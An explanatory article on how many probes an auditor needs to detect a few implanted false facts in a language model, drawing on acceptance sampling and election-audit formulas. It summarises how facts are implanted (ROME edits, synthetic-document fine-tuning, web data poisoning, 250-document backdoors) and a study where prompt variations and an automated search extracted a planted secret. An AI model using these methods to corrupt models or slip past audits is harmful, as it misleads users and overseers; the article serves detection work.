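# How many probes it takes to detect a few implanted false facts in a language model

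## What is sparse knowledge corruption, and what is a probe?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage continues. Training on very large collections of text also gives it factual knowledge, stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can look up a fact in the weights as they would in a database, so finding out which city a model gives as the capital of France generally requires asking it. Sparse knowledge corruption means deliberately changing a model so that it gets a handful of facts wrong but otherwise answers as before. Someone who receives such a model without knowing which facts to suspect has to search for a few wrong answers among a great many right ones, using a limited number of questions.

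Here, a fact is a question with a checkable answer, such as "What is the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen?" A question of opinion, such as "Was the French Revolution a good thing?", doesn't count. Researchers who edit models usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a corruption as a swap of the object alone, so that (vaccines, contain, antigens) becomes (vaccines, contain, microchips). An implanted false fact is the result of making such a swap deliberately. Every model also gets some facts wrong without anyone tampering with it, and these natural errors make the auditor's job much harder.

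A probe is one question put to the model together with the grading of its answer. (Interpretability researchers also use "probe" for a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states, which is better called an "activation classifier".) The definition includes grading because grading can go wrong too. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, implanted false facts about capital cities and found that they could not grade replies by searching for the city's name, since one reply may name both the true capital and the false one. They instead had two people label 660 answers by hand, and the two agreed on 656.

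### Three ways to implant a false fact

Locate-and-edit methods change a small, targeted part of the weights. ROME, the standard example, finds the layer where the model appears to store the link between a subject and an object, then writes a new link into that layer. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) used this kind of update to falsify biomedical facts by changing about 1.1% of a model's weights. The attacker needs the weights but no training corpus, which suits someone who downloads an open model, edits it and uploads it again. The edit does not always work. Using ROME, Chen and colleagues got Llama3-8b to give the false answer in 90% of cases when the falsehood concerned common knowledge, and in 52% when it concerned specialist terminology.

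Synthetic document fine-tuning implants a false fact through further training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the falsehood is true. A language model turns the description into news articles, textbooks, academic papers and other documents, and the target model trains on 40,000 of them for a single fact. The researchers also mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and put a marker at the start of each synthetic document. Without those two steps, the model mentioned the implanted fact too often in reply to unrelated questions, so a careless implanter would leave a model that is fairly easy to catch. Done properly, the method often produces falsehoods that survive direct challenge and carry over into related tasks. A locate-and-edit method, tested for comparison, mostly failed at both.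 The researchers' purpose was benign, as they see control over a model's beliefs as a possible safety tool.

An attacker can poison training data without access to the model, by putting false text where a developer's web crawler will collect it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often comments under web pages would end up in training data. They detected comments on 3.4% of crawled pages; 71.9% of the comments they inserted in simulation survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers apply. Together, these rates imply that 0.13% of pages could carry poison into the training data, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the corpus they studied (0.067%). The effect of such text on a model is less clear. With poison at 0.001% of training tokens (the word fragments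 that a model reads), their largest model favoured the promoted brand in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a model trained without the poison. After instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the gap shrank to 2.3 points. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents were enough to implant backdoors, behaviours that stay dormant until a prompt contains a secret trigger, in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. This does not show that 250 documents could overturn a fact that thousands of other pages state correctly.

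### Why benchmark scores do not reveal it

The usual check on a new model is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions scored by the share the model answers correctly. Even if a benchmark covers 10,000 facts, including all ten that someone has corrupted, the score falls by at most 10/10,000, or 0.1 percentage points. It falls by less if the model already had some of the ten wrong. A benchmark of 1,000 questions drawn at random from the same facts would contain one corrupted fact on average, so the expected drop is also at most 0.1 points. A benchmark on other subjects would contain none of the corrupted facts.

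A model that scores 80% on 10,000 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000), or 0.4 percentage points, from the choice of questions alone. The 0.1-point drop is a quarter of that. An auditor who compares only the total scores will therefore miss the ten changes, but one who compares the old and new answers to each question would see them, provided the model had not otherwise changed.

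Experiments with edited models match the arithmetic. Chen and colleagues made one malicious ROME edit at a time to Llama3-8b and averaged the results over five edits. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 62.40% to 61.12%, and accuracy on three other benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 0.6 points. Edits that corrected an error lowered the BoolQ score further, to 59.92%, so the scores could not be used to tell malicious edits from corrections. Han and colleagues tested their attack on 1,025 false biomedical facts and found no change in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text. But the effect did show up on questions aimed at the altered facts. When they put false statements written to match questions from the US medical licensing exam into a Llama-3 model, its answers to that exam changed in 36% of cases.

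Fine-tuning can lower a model's test scores even when the training statements are true. Tian and Rizoiu trained one copy of a model on false statements about capitals and another on matched true statements, then gave both the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Both copies scored about four points below the original model. The copy trained on falsehoods scored 0.31 points lower than the other, a difference whose 95% interval includes zero. An auditor who sees a drop can therefore infer only that somebody has trained the model further, which is also true of almost all models in circulation that have no implanted falsehoods.

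The best-known result is from *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, which Alber and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to TechSpot, they picked 60 medical topics in the Pile, a common training corpus, and replaced some of the text on them with misinformation written by GPT-3.5. They then reduced the amount of misinformation to find the level at which it stopped doing harm. When it made up 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. Carew, in a summary for physicians, reports that the same amount made an inaccurate response about 5% more likely (P = 0.038). These are presumably different measures of the same harm, and the second is only modestly significant. TechSpot quotes the team as saying that the poisoned models performed "comparable to control models across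 all five medical benchmarks". Checking outputs against a store of known medical relationships detected the poisoning much better, with 91.9% sensitivity to malicious content in a simulation, according to NYU Langone, the institution behind the study.

The poisoned data covered whole topics, and the model also gave harmful answers on medical subjects that the researchers had not targeted, so this corruption was not sparse. But if five benchmarks cannot detect a model with that much wrong with it, there is little reason to expect them to detect one with ten false facts.

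Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, give the scores one by one. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on clean or poisoned answers for three medical tasks. The poisoned training was anything but subtle in its effect: the share of patients for whom the model recommended vaccination went from 99.5% with clean training to 20.4%, and dangerous drug combinations rose from 0.5% to 60.2%. Accuracy on three medical benchmarks, in per cent, looked like this:

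| Task | MedQA, clean / poisoned | MedMCQA, clean / poisoned | PubMedQA, clean / poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination advice | 81.93 / 78.87 | 73.58 / 69.88 | 64.30 / 62.30 |
| Drug prescribing | 80.83 / 80.20 | 73.06 / 71.72 | 67.70 / 61.20 |
| Diagnostic tests | 80.20 / 81.46 | 72.36 / 72.70 | 61.60 / 64.30 |

Yang and colleagues call the performance of the poisoned and clean models similar, which slightly understates the 6.5-point gap on PubMedQA. But the three clean models also differ from one another by up to 6.1 points on that benchmark, and the model poisoned to order needless tests scored higher than its clean counterpart on all three benchmarks. An auditor with only these scores could not tell which of the six models were poisoned.

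However, crude implantation can show up in benchmark scores. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) trained models only on statements about 52 items and varied the share of statements that were false. Scores on HellaSwag, a commonsense reasoning test, fell sharply in every condition with false statements and only modestly in a control without them. Scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to catch falsehoods, stayed largely stable.

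### The quantities, and one example

The auditor draws questions from a catalogue, a list of facts, and a few symbols describe the situation:

- N is the number of facts in the catalogue.
- k is the number of implanted false facts among them.
- n is the number of probes the auditor uses.
- β is the accepted probability of missing all k.
- ε, the hit rate, is the chance that one probe lands on a corrupted answer. If the auditor picks facts uniformly at random, ε = k/N.

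In the running example, N = 10,000, k = 10 and β = 0.05. The hit rate is therefore one in a thousand, and the auditor wants the smallest n that gives a 95% chance of catching at least one implanted fact. A real auditor does not know k, so k = 10 is better treated as a design choice. It is the smallest number of implanted facts for which the audit should achieve that 95% chance.

A probe can test a corrupted fact without revealing the corruption. The sensitivity s is the chance that a probe on a corrupted fact reveals the corruption, and the false-alarm rate f is the chance that a probe on a sound fact looks like corruption. In the simplest case, s = 1, f = 0, and each implanted fact changes the answer to exactly one question. In practice, a falsehood may also change the answers to other questions.

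### Detecting, identifying and counting

"Finding the corruption" can mean three things, which require very different numbers of probes. Detection means establishing that something in the catalogue is corrupted. The auditor can stop after finding any one of the ten corrupted facts, and that is enough for a hospital to send the model back.

Identification means determining which facts are corrupted, and anyone who wants to repair the model has to do it. Any fact that hasn't been probed might be false. If n probes cover n different facts out of N, the chance that they include all ten corrupted ones is close to (n/N)¹⁰. With N = 10,000, n has to be about 9,949 for that chance to reach 95%. The auditor therefore has to probe nearly the whole catalogue, at least when each probe tests a single fact.

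Estimating k falls in between, and it takes more probes than one might guess. An auditor with enough probes to detect corruption may still have almost no idea how much of it there is. The natural estimate is the number of hits multiplied by N/n. If the true value of k is ten, the auditor expects one hit after 1,000 random probes, and one hit more or fewer moves the estimate from ten to twenty or to zero. The estimate's standard deviation is about 9.5 at that point, and it is still 3.2 after 5,000 probes, which is half the catalogue.

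### What the auditor may have

The number of probes each goal requires also depends on what the auditor can see. An auditor may have five kinds of access, in various combinations.

- Answers only. The auditor sends questions and reads replies, as any customer of a hosted model can.
- Output probabilities. Churina and colleagues measure a fact as log p(true answer) − log p(false answer), which shows how strongly a model prefers one to the other. This can expose damage that the answers hide. In one small model of Tian and Rizoiu, some facts still came out right after the false training, but the true capital's lead had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability).
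- Weights. With these the auditor can look for traces of tampering without asking about each fact. Yang and colleagues, for instance, found larger values in the weights that fine-tuning had added when more of the training samples were poisoned.
- A reference model, meaning a trusted copy or earlier version. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, compare a hosted model's answers with those of its reference on questions near the edge of its knowledge, repeatable mistakes included. They caught all 155 substitutions of one model for another, with no false alarm on 16 controls. A substituted model differs in a great many answers, though, and a model with ten implanted facts does not. Some methods that read internal states need a reference as well: the detector in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) requires the model's own base version or an honest checkpoint.
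- The truth, in the form of an answer key for the catalogue.

An answer key shows which answers are wrong, but not whether tampering caused the errors. A reference model shows which answers have changed, but legitimate retraining also changes answers, sometimes for the better. With both, the auditor can pick out the answers that were right before and are wrong now. This list is much shorter, though it will still include some errors caused by ordinary forgetting.

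## How many random probes are needed when every fact can be listed?

In the easiest case for an auditor, the catalogue lists every implanted false fact, probes never err (s = 1 and f = 0), and the auditor can tell a natural error from an implanted one. No real auditor is in this position, but the case gives a baseline. Factory inspectors worked out most of the mathematics for it a century ago.

### Acceptance sampling

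A buyer who receives 1,000 machine parts can test a random sample instead of every part, and accept or reject the whole delivery based on the result. This is called acceptance sampling. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, set out a version for the Bell telephone system. They call the delivery a lot, meaning a batch of pieces produced under essentially the same conditions. The inspector tests n pieces from the lot and accepts it if the number of defects is no higher than a limit fixed beforehand, called the acceptance number. Otherwise, the inspector examines every remaining piece.

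The consumer's risk is the chance that a sampling plan accepts a lot with an unacceptable level of defects, and the producer's risk is the chance that it rejects a lot of normal quality. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives their standard values as 0.10 and 0.05, respectively. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* describes the operating characteristic curve, which plots the probability of accepting a lot against the share of defects in it. Both risks can be read from this curve.

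In an audit for implanted facts, the catalogue is the lot, each implanted false fact is a defect, and β is the consumer's risk. The acceptance number should be zero, so that one confirmed hit fails the model. In a factory, an acceptance number of zero would often be a bad plan. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, work through a lot of 1,000 pieces in which the buyer will tolerate 3% defects, at a consumer's risk of 10%. With an acceptance number of zero, the inspector tests only 75 pieces, but a normal lot, with 0.45% defects, fails 28.7% of the time. With an acceptance number of two, the sample grows to 170 pieces and the failure rate drops to 4.2%. Because every failed lot must be inspected in full, the plan with the larger sample requires less inspection overall, an average of 205 pieces per lot instead of 340.

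That argument for leniency doesn't apply here, because a normal lot of parts has a few defects but a clean model has no implanted false facts. With perfect probes, a clean model can never fail, so tolerating a hit would only increase the number of probes needed. In the running example (N = 10,000, k = 10, β = 0.05), tolerating one hit would raise that number from 2,588 to about 3,940 for the same consumer's risk. This holds only if each hit is confirmed as an implant. If natural errors can be mistaken for implanted ones, the producer's risk comes back.

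### The chance of missing everything

Suppose first that the auditor draws each question from the whole catalogue, including facts already asked about. A single probe misses with probability 1 − ε. The draws are independent, so the probability that all n of them miss is

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The auditor wants this to be at most β. Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − ε) is negative, gives

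n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the right-hand side is 2,994.2, so the auditor needs 2,995 probes. The same calculation appears elsewhere in machine learning. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) also gives 2,995 as the number of human-written documents that an AI-text detector must process without a false alert to show that its false-alert rate is below one in a thousand. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) uses the formula to plan how many of a search system's discarded items to check for relevant ones.

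When ε is small, ln(1 − ε) is very nearly −ε, and the formula simplifies to

n ≈ ln(1/β) / ε

An auditor who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one corrupted fact needs roughly 3/ε probes, since ln 20 is 2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A sample of this size contains three corrupted facts on average. One would be enough to fail the model, but the number of hits varies from sample to sample, and the chance of getting none falls to 5% only when the average reaches about three.

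A perfect probe gives the same result however often the auditor repeats it, so it makes sense to ask about each fact only once, which is called sampling without replacement. The first probe misses with probability (N − k)/N. If it does, N − 1 facts remain, of which N − k − 1 are sound, so the second misses with probability (N − k − 1)/(N − 1). Continuing in this way for n probes gives

(N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − k − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

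This is the hypergeometric probability of no hits. Every miss removes a sound fact and leaves all k corrupted ones in place, so each factor is a little smaller than the one before, and the product shrinks faster than (1 − ε)ⁿ. In the running example, the probability first falls below 5% at n = 2,588, which is 407 fewer probes than the auditor would need if questions could repeat.

The only randomness in this calculation is in the auditor's choice of questions, so the formula holds however the attacker chose the ten facts, provided that the attacker cannot predict the questions. If the 2,588 questions came from a published list, the attacker could corrupt ten facts that are not on it. A convenience sample is also inadequate, because without formal random selection the confidence in the result is unknown, according to LibreTexts' *Sampling to Detect Disease*, from a veterinary textbook.

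### A formula from election audits

A computer can find n by trying one value after another, but it's hard to see from a product of 2,588 factors how n depends on N and k. A much clearer formula comes from the study of elections. After a machine-counted vote, officials can check the result by recounting the paper ballots from a random sample of precincts. They face the same problem as the auditor, with tampered precincts in place of implanted facts, and may have only a pocket calculator to solve it.

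Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, started with the rule of three and corrected it for repeats. For a county of 400 precincts, ten of them corrupted, the rule calls for 120 draws with replacement. Some precincts would be drawn more than once, so only about 104 different ones would appear. Rivest proposed drawing that many different precincts instead. The exact number needed is 103. His general estimate for 95% confidence is n ≈ N(1 − e^(−3/k)), which gives 2,592 for the running example, four more probes than needed. He had no proof that the estimate was always large enough, but in his numerical checks, for populations of up to 5,000, it was almost never too small.

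The proof followed in 2007 from Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*. It depends on looking at the problem from the other side. Fix the n facts that the auditor will probe, and imagine the k corruptions landing at random on the catalogue. The chance that none of them lands on a probed fact is the same as before, but the calculation is now much shorter. The first corruption misses the probed facts with probability (N − n)/N, the second with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on for k factors. In the running example, that means ten factors instead of 2,588. (Dodge and Romig had already made this swap in the appendix to their 1929 paper, to get a better approximation for their charts.)

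None of the k factors is larger than 1 − n/N, so the chance of missing everything is at most (1 − n/N)^k. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives N(1 − β^(1/k)), which is Rivest's estimate with the exact ln(1/β) in place of 3. A tighter bound replaces the denominators N, N − 1, …, N − k + 1 with their average, and leads to the formula that Aslam and colleagues recommend, rounded up to a whole number:

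n ≈ (N − (k − 1)/2) × (1 − β^(1/k))

The second factor is the share of the catalogue that the auditor has to cover. For the sample to miss all ten corrupted facts with a probability of only 0.05, it must miss each one with a probability of about 0.741, because 0.741^10 is about 0.05. The chance of missing a fact equals the share of the catalogue left out of the sample, so the auditor can leave out about 74.1% and must probe the other 25.9%.

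The first factor is the size of the catalogue minus a small correction, because two corruptions cannot land on the same entry. Here it is 9,995.5 instead of 10,000, which reduces the sample by one probe. Aslam and colleagues prove that the formula never gives too small a sample. At 95% confidence, its result exceeds the exact solution by less than 1.5 probes before rounding.

The same formula applies outside elections. LibreTexts uses it for a herd of 1,000 pigs, ten of them diseased, and finds that a vet must examine 258 to be 95% sure of seeing at least one case. Nuclear inspectors also base their sample size on the chance of finding at least one defect, assuming there are enough defective items to add up to a significant quantity of nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses its own approximation, and Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample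 Size Calculation*, found that it overestimates the required sample size by at most three.

### The budget for a catalogue of 10,000 facts

The number of probes for a 95% chance of catching at least one implanted fact depends heavily on k:

| Implanted facts (k) | Hit rate (ε) | Probes, with repeats | Probes, no repeats | Share of catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 299 | 294 | 2.9% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 598 | 581 | 5.8% |
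| 20 | 0.2% | 1,497 | 1,390 | 13.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,588 | 25.9% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 5,990 | 4,507 | 45.1% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 14,978 | 7,764 | 77.6% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 29,956 | 9,500 | 95.0% |

For 50 or 100 implanted facts, the two methods of drawing hardly differ. AusVet's *Important formulae for surveillance* (2012), a reference sheet for animal-health surveys, allows the simpler formula when the sample is under 10% of the population, and that threshold seems about right here. For a single implanted fact, the simpler formula is useless because it requires three times as many questions as there are facts.

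Raising the chance of detection takes few extra probes compared with preparing for fewer implanted facts. With k = 10, the auditor needs 2,056 probes for a 90% chance of detection, 3,689 for 99% and 4,986 for 99.9%. Going from 95% to 99.9% cuts the risk of a miss to a fiftieth and requires slightly less than twice as many probes. Preparing for one implanted fact instead of ten, at 95%, requires 3.7 times as many.

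A program that compares short answers with a key could easily grade 2,588 probes, but a person who took a minute over each would need 43 hours. The 2,588 answers are about four times the 660 that Tian and Rizoiu had people label by hand. A model that passes needs all 2,588 probes, but a corrupted model will usually need fewer, because the auditor can stop at the first hit. If ten corrupted facts are scattered through a randomly ordered list of 10,000, the first one comes up, on average, at about question 909.

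The hard part is choosing k. Election officials can calculate it from the margin of victory. If a candidate won by 1% in a county of 400 equal precincts, and nobody would risk altering more than 20% of the votes in any one of them, then a cheat must have corrupted at least ten precincts to change the winner. Vets can use what they know about disease. LibreTexts points out that infections spread, so a herd with one sick animal is likely to have several. An auditor of a language model can't make either inference. Aslam and colleagues assume that an adversary will corrupt as few objects as the goal requires, and for someone who wants a model to give a dangerous dose of one drug, that number may be one. An audit planned for k = 10 is therefore less likely to catch an adversary who needs fewer false facts.

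### Why the size of the catalogue matters

People who know a little about opinion polls will expect the size of the catalogue to make almost no difference to the number of probes needed. Aslam and colleagues illustrate this with sand. If a fixed fraction of the grains is black and the sand is well mixed, a handful from a cup, a bucket or a beach is enough to find a black grain.

But an attacker who implants ten false facts has not corrupted a fixed fraction of anything. The right picture is ten black grains, and it matters very much whether they are in a cup or on a beach. The table gives the number of probes for 95% confidence under each assumption:

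| Catalogue size (N) | Ten implanted facts | One implanted fact per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 258 | 950 |
| 10,000 | 2,588 | 2,588 |
| 100,000 | 25,886 | 2,950 |
| 1,000,000 | 258,865 | 2,990 |

In the right-hand column, the number of probes needed levels off just below 3,000, which matches the polling intuition. In the middle column, it grows in proportion to the catalogue because, when k is small compared with N, the formula's first factor is close to N and the second doesn't depend on N. Detecting a fixed number of implanted facts therefore requires probing a fixed share of the catalogue, which is about 26% for ten facts at 95%.

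Adding sound facts to the catalogue therefore makes the audit more expensive without making it any more likely to succeed. Cutting the catalogue down has the opposite effect, but only if the corrupted facts stay in. A hospital that could narrow 10,000 facts to the 1,000 it relies on would need 258 probes if all ten corrupted facts were among them, and 950 if only one was. (Giving the more harmful facts a higher chance of selection is a less drastic version of the same bet.)

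Setting the sample as a percentage of the population works for this problem if the percentage suits the k in question. California required election officials to check 1%. Rivest criticises such rules, as do Aslam and colleagues. By the rule of three, a 1% sample gives 95% confidence of detecting corruption only if at least 300 objects are corrupted, whatever the size of the population. In the running example, a 1% sample would be 100 probes, which would miss all ten implanted facts about 90% of the time.

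### What 300 and 3,000 probes can detect

An auditor with a fixed budget can turn the question round and ask which values of k it covers. The operating characteristic answers this. For a catalogue of 10,000 facts and an acceptance number of zero, the chance that the model passes is:

| Implanted facts (k) | Passes 300 probes | Passes 3,000 probes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 97.0% | 70.0% |
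| 2 | 94.1% | 49.0% |
| 5 | 85.9% | 16.8% |
| 10 | 73.7% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 54.3% | 0.08% |
| 50 | 21.7% | below 0.01% |
| 100 | 4.7% | below 0.01% |

With 300 probes, the auditor has a 95% chance of finding at least one implanted fact only if the model contains 98 or more. With 3,000 probes, nine are enough. In the running example, where the model has ten implanted facts, going from 300 to 3,000 probes raises the chance of detection from 26.3% to 97.2%.

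An ideal plan would pass every model with no implanted facts and fail every model with any. *Attribute Sampling Plans* notes that the curve approaches this ideal as the sampled share of the lot grows, but how quickly it does so depends on k, the number of implanted facts. With ten implanted facts, most of the improvement comes from probing the first quarter of the catalogue. With one, the chance of detection equals the share of the catalogue the auditor has probed, so the last thousand questions raise it by as much as the first thousand.

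## What does an audit that finds nothing prove?

Suppose an auditor carries out a plan fixed in advance, using perfect probes, and none of them hits an implanted false fact. When planning, the auditor chose a hit rate ε and calculated the number of probes n needed to detect it. Now the auditor can use n to work out which values of ε are still believable. A clean audit can rule out rates so high that they would probably have produced a hit, but it can't show that ε is zero.

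### The highest hit rate that fits a clean audit

If the auditor draws with replacement, all n probes miss with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The auditor rules out every rate for which this probability is below β. The highest rate left satisfies (1 − ε)ⁿ = β, and solving for ε gives the upper bound

ε ≤ 1 − β^(1/n)

Statisticians call this the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound for zero events. After 3,000 clean probes, with β = 0.05, it is 0.0998%.

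Because β^(1/n) equals e^(−ln(1/β)/n), and e^(−x) is close to 1 − x when x is small, the bound is approximately ln(1/β)/n. At 95% confidence this is about 3/n, the better-known form of the rule of three. The approximation is always slightly too high. It gives 0.1% for 3,000 probes and 10% for 30 probes, though the exact bound for 30 is 9.5%.

Doctors use the rule to interpret a run of good results. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. After 100 operations without a death, the risk of death could still be as high as 3%. Drug companies also use the rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance favours it even for classifying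 how common a side effect is when it was discovered only after the drug went on sale. This can make some side effects look more common than they are, because 3/n is the highest plausible rate, not an estimate of the actual one.

### From a rate to a number of facts

Multiplying the bound by N turns it into a number of facts. For 3,000 clean probes from a catalogue of 10 million, this gives about 9,980. The exact calculation, which allows for the auditor never asking the same question twice, gives almost the same answer:

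| Catalogue size (N) | Most implanted facts consistent with 3,000 clean probes |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 98 |
| 1,000,000 | 996 |
| 10,000,000 | 9,979 |

The bound on the rate is close to 0.1% in every row, so the four audits would look almost equally good in a report that gave only the rate. But someone who cares about a single dangerous falsehood learns very little from the last audit.

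When the sample is a large part of the catalogue, multiplying gives too high a bound. In the running example, 2,588 clean probes give a bound of 11 facts by multiplication and 9 by the exact calculation. The exact bound is 9 because the auditor chose the sample size to rule out ten or more.

The same limit applies to checks on a model's weights. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) considers a verifier who recomputes randomly chosen blocks of a compressed model to see whether anyone has altered them. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million such blocks. If the verifier checked 3,000 and found none altered, nearly 27,000 others could still be altered, by the formula above.

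### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes the audit plan, and the auditor knows it before asking the first question. If many auditors followed the 2,588-probe plan on models with ten implanted facts each, about 95% of them would get a hit. A clean audit therefore doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the model has fewer than ten implanted facts. For example, if every audited model had ten implanted facts, the plan would still flag about 95% of the models, but every model that passed would be corrupted.

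*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* makes the same distinction for its own zero-event bound, which holds over repeated audits of a fixed size and is not a probability about the system being tested. An auditor who stops early or changes the plan depending on the results needs a different calculation. The bound also requires independent draws, and items with a shared origin may not be independent. For example, thirty rewordings of one question do not count as thirty random draws from the catalogue.

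### How likely is it that the model is corrupted?

A hospital deciding whether to use a model wants exactly the probability that the confidence bound doesn't give. To get it, the hospital needs a prior, meaning a probability of corruption judged before the audit. Bayes' rule then combines the prior p with the chance m that a corrupted model passes:

P(corrupted, given a clean audit) = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

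Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model has ten implanted facts and a 99% chance that it has none. With 2,588 probes, the probability m that a corrupted model passes is 0.05. Out of 10,000 such models, 100 would be corrupted, and about 5 of those would pass along with the 9,900 clean ones. A model that passes therefore has a 5 in 9,905 chance of being corrupted, or about 0.05%.

The answer depends on the prior in two ways. One is how likely corruption seemed beforehand, and the other is how many facts the attacker would have implanted. If the attacker implanted only one, the same audit misses it with probability 0.741:

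| Prior probability of corruption | After a clean audit, if corruption means ten facts | After a clean audit, if it means one fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.74% |
| 10% | 0.55% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 43% |
| 90% | 31% | 87% |

The clean audit cuts the odds of a ten-fact attack by a factor of 20 but hardly changes the odds of a one-fact attack. If the two kinds of attack were equally likely beforehand, one-fact attacks account for about 94% of the remaining probability of an attack.

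Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that a neutral prior, which favours no particular rate, doesn't avoid the issue when there have been no events. Their example is a new X-ray contrast agent given to 167 patients without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the risk. A uniform prior gives nearly the same limit, but other standard "neutral" priors give limits as close to zero as one likes. A prior based on the old agent, which harmed 0.15% of patients, gives a limit of 0.11%.

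Winkler and colleagues also object to using the upper bound as a cautious input to further calculations. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three upper bound as the test's false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder below 2%. Their own best estimate of the rate put it at about 5%, so the supposedly cautious figure had made the disorder look less likely. An auditor can avoid this by reporting the number of probes and the chance of a miss, so that readers can apply their own priors.

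### An experiment with planted secrets

To measure how often a limited audit misses something, a researcher needs to know everything there is to find. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) knew this because they planted secrets, rather than false facts, in a model. They fine-tuned the model to associate each secret, an invented 16-character code, with a project name, and trained it to refuse requests for the code.

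For each secret, Feng and Stiller wrote 4,096 prompts by combining eight ways of framing the speaker's role, eight forms of request, eight output formats and eight kinds of pressure. They gave the model every prompt and had a program check each reply for the code. The full set of prompts corresponds to the catalogue, and the prompts that leak the code correspond to the implanted facts. They tested 48 pairs of a secret and a model version, using two sizes of the open model Qwen3. When they ran the prompts one at a time, 30 of the 48 pairs leaked the code on at least one prompt. None of the 16 controls, which used the original models without the secrets, leaked.

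With the complete results in hand, they calculated what a random sample of the prompts would have missed:

| Prompts drawn, out of 4,096 | Expected share of the 30 leaking pairs missed entirely |
|---|---|
| 16 | 80.74% |
| 32 | 72.12% |
| 64 | 62.45% |
| 128 | 51.99% |
| 256 | 41.06% |

These figures come from the hypergeometric formula, so they don't test it. The experiment adds the real distribution of leaks, which was very uneven. The 30 pairs averaged 83 leaking prompts, and if every pair had had 83, a sample of 256 prompts would have missed fewer than 1% of the pairs. But the actual counts ranged from 1 to 722. Thirteen pairs had seven or fewer, and these account for 10.46 of the 12.32 pairs that the sample would miss on average. To have a 95% chance of catching a pair with 20 leaking prompts, an auditor must draw 569 prompts. This rises to 1,426 for a pair with seven leaking prompts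 and 3,892, nearly the whole set, for a pair with one.

An auditor could have seen this from the confidence bound. After 256 clean prompts, the bound still allows up to 46 leaking prompts out of 4,096, and 20 of the 30 leaking pairs had 46 or fewer.

Feng and Stiller also tried a rule that favoured prompts similar to those that had already leaked. With 256 prompts, it found 27.55% of a pair's leaking prompts, against an expected 6.25% for random selection. But it found no leaking prompts for 43.33% of the pairs, about the same share as random selection would. (Both figures for the rule are medians over ten runs.) This is expected because the rule only helps after the first leak has been found, and one leak is enough to detect the problem.

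### When the same prompt gives a different answer

A model can answer the same prompt differently depending on how the auditor runs it. Feng and Stiller ran the full set of prompts both in batches of eight and one at a time, with the model always choosing its most likely next token. They found 2,489 leaks in batches and 2,485 singly, but of the 2,658 cases that leaked in at least one run, 342 leaked in only one. The likely cause is small differences in rounding, which can change which token the model ranks first.

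Running the prompts in batches and running them singly gave the same verdict for 47 of the 48 pairs. The remaining pair leaked on one prompt in the batched run and on none when the prompts ran singly. Repeating the single-prompt run in the same order reproduced every output exactly, so the disagreement wasn't random noise. An auditor who wants to certify a model should therefore run it the way its users will, or at least state how the test differed.

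The same pair also shows that a model can pass every prompt on a list and still leak its secret to a prompt outside it. This model passed all 4,096 single prompts, but in an earlier experiment, an automated search that kept rewriting its prompts had extracted the secret within 256 queries. Likewise, auditing every fact in a catalogue proves nothing about facts outside it.

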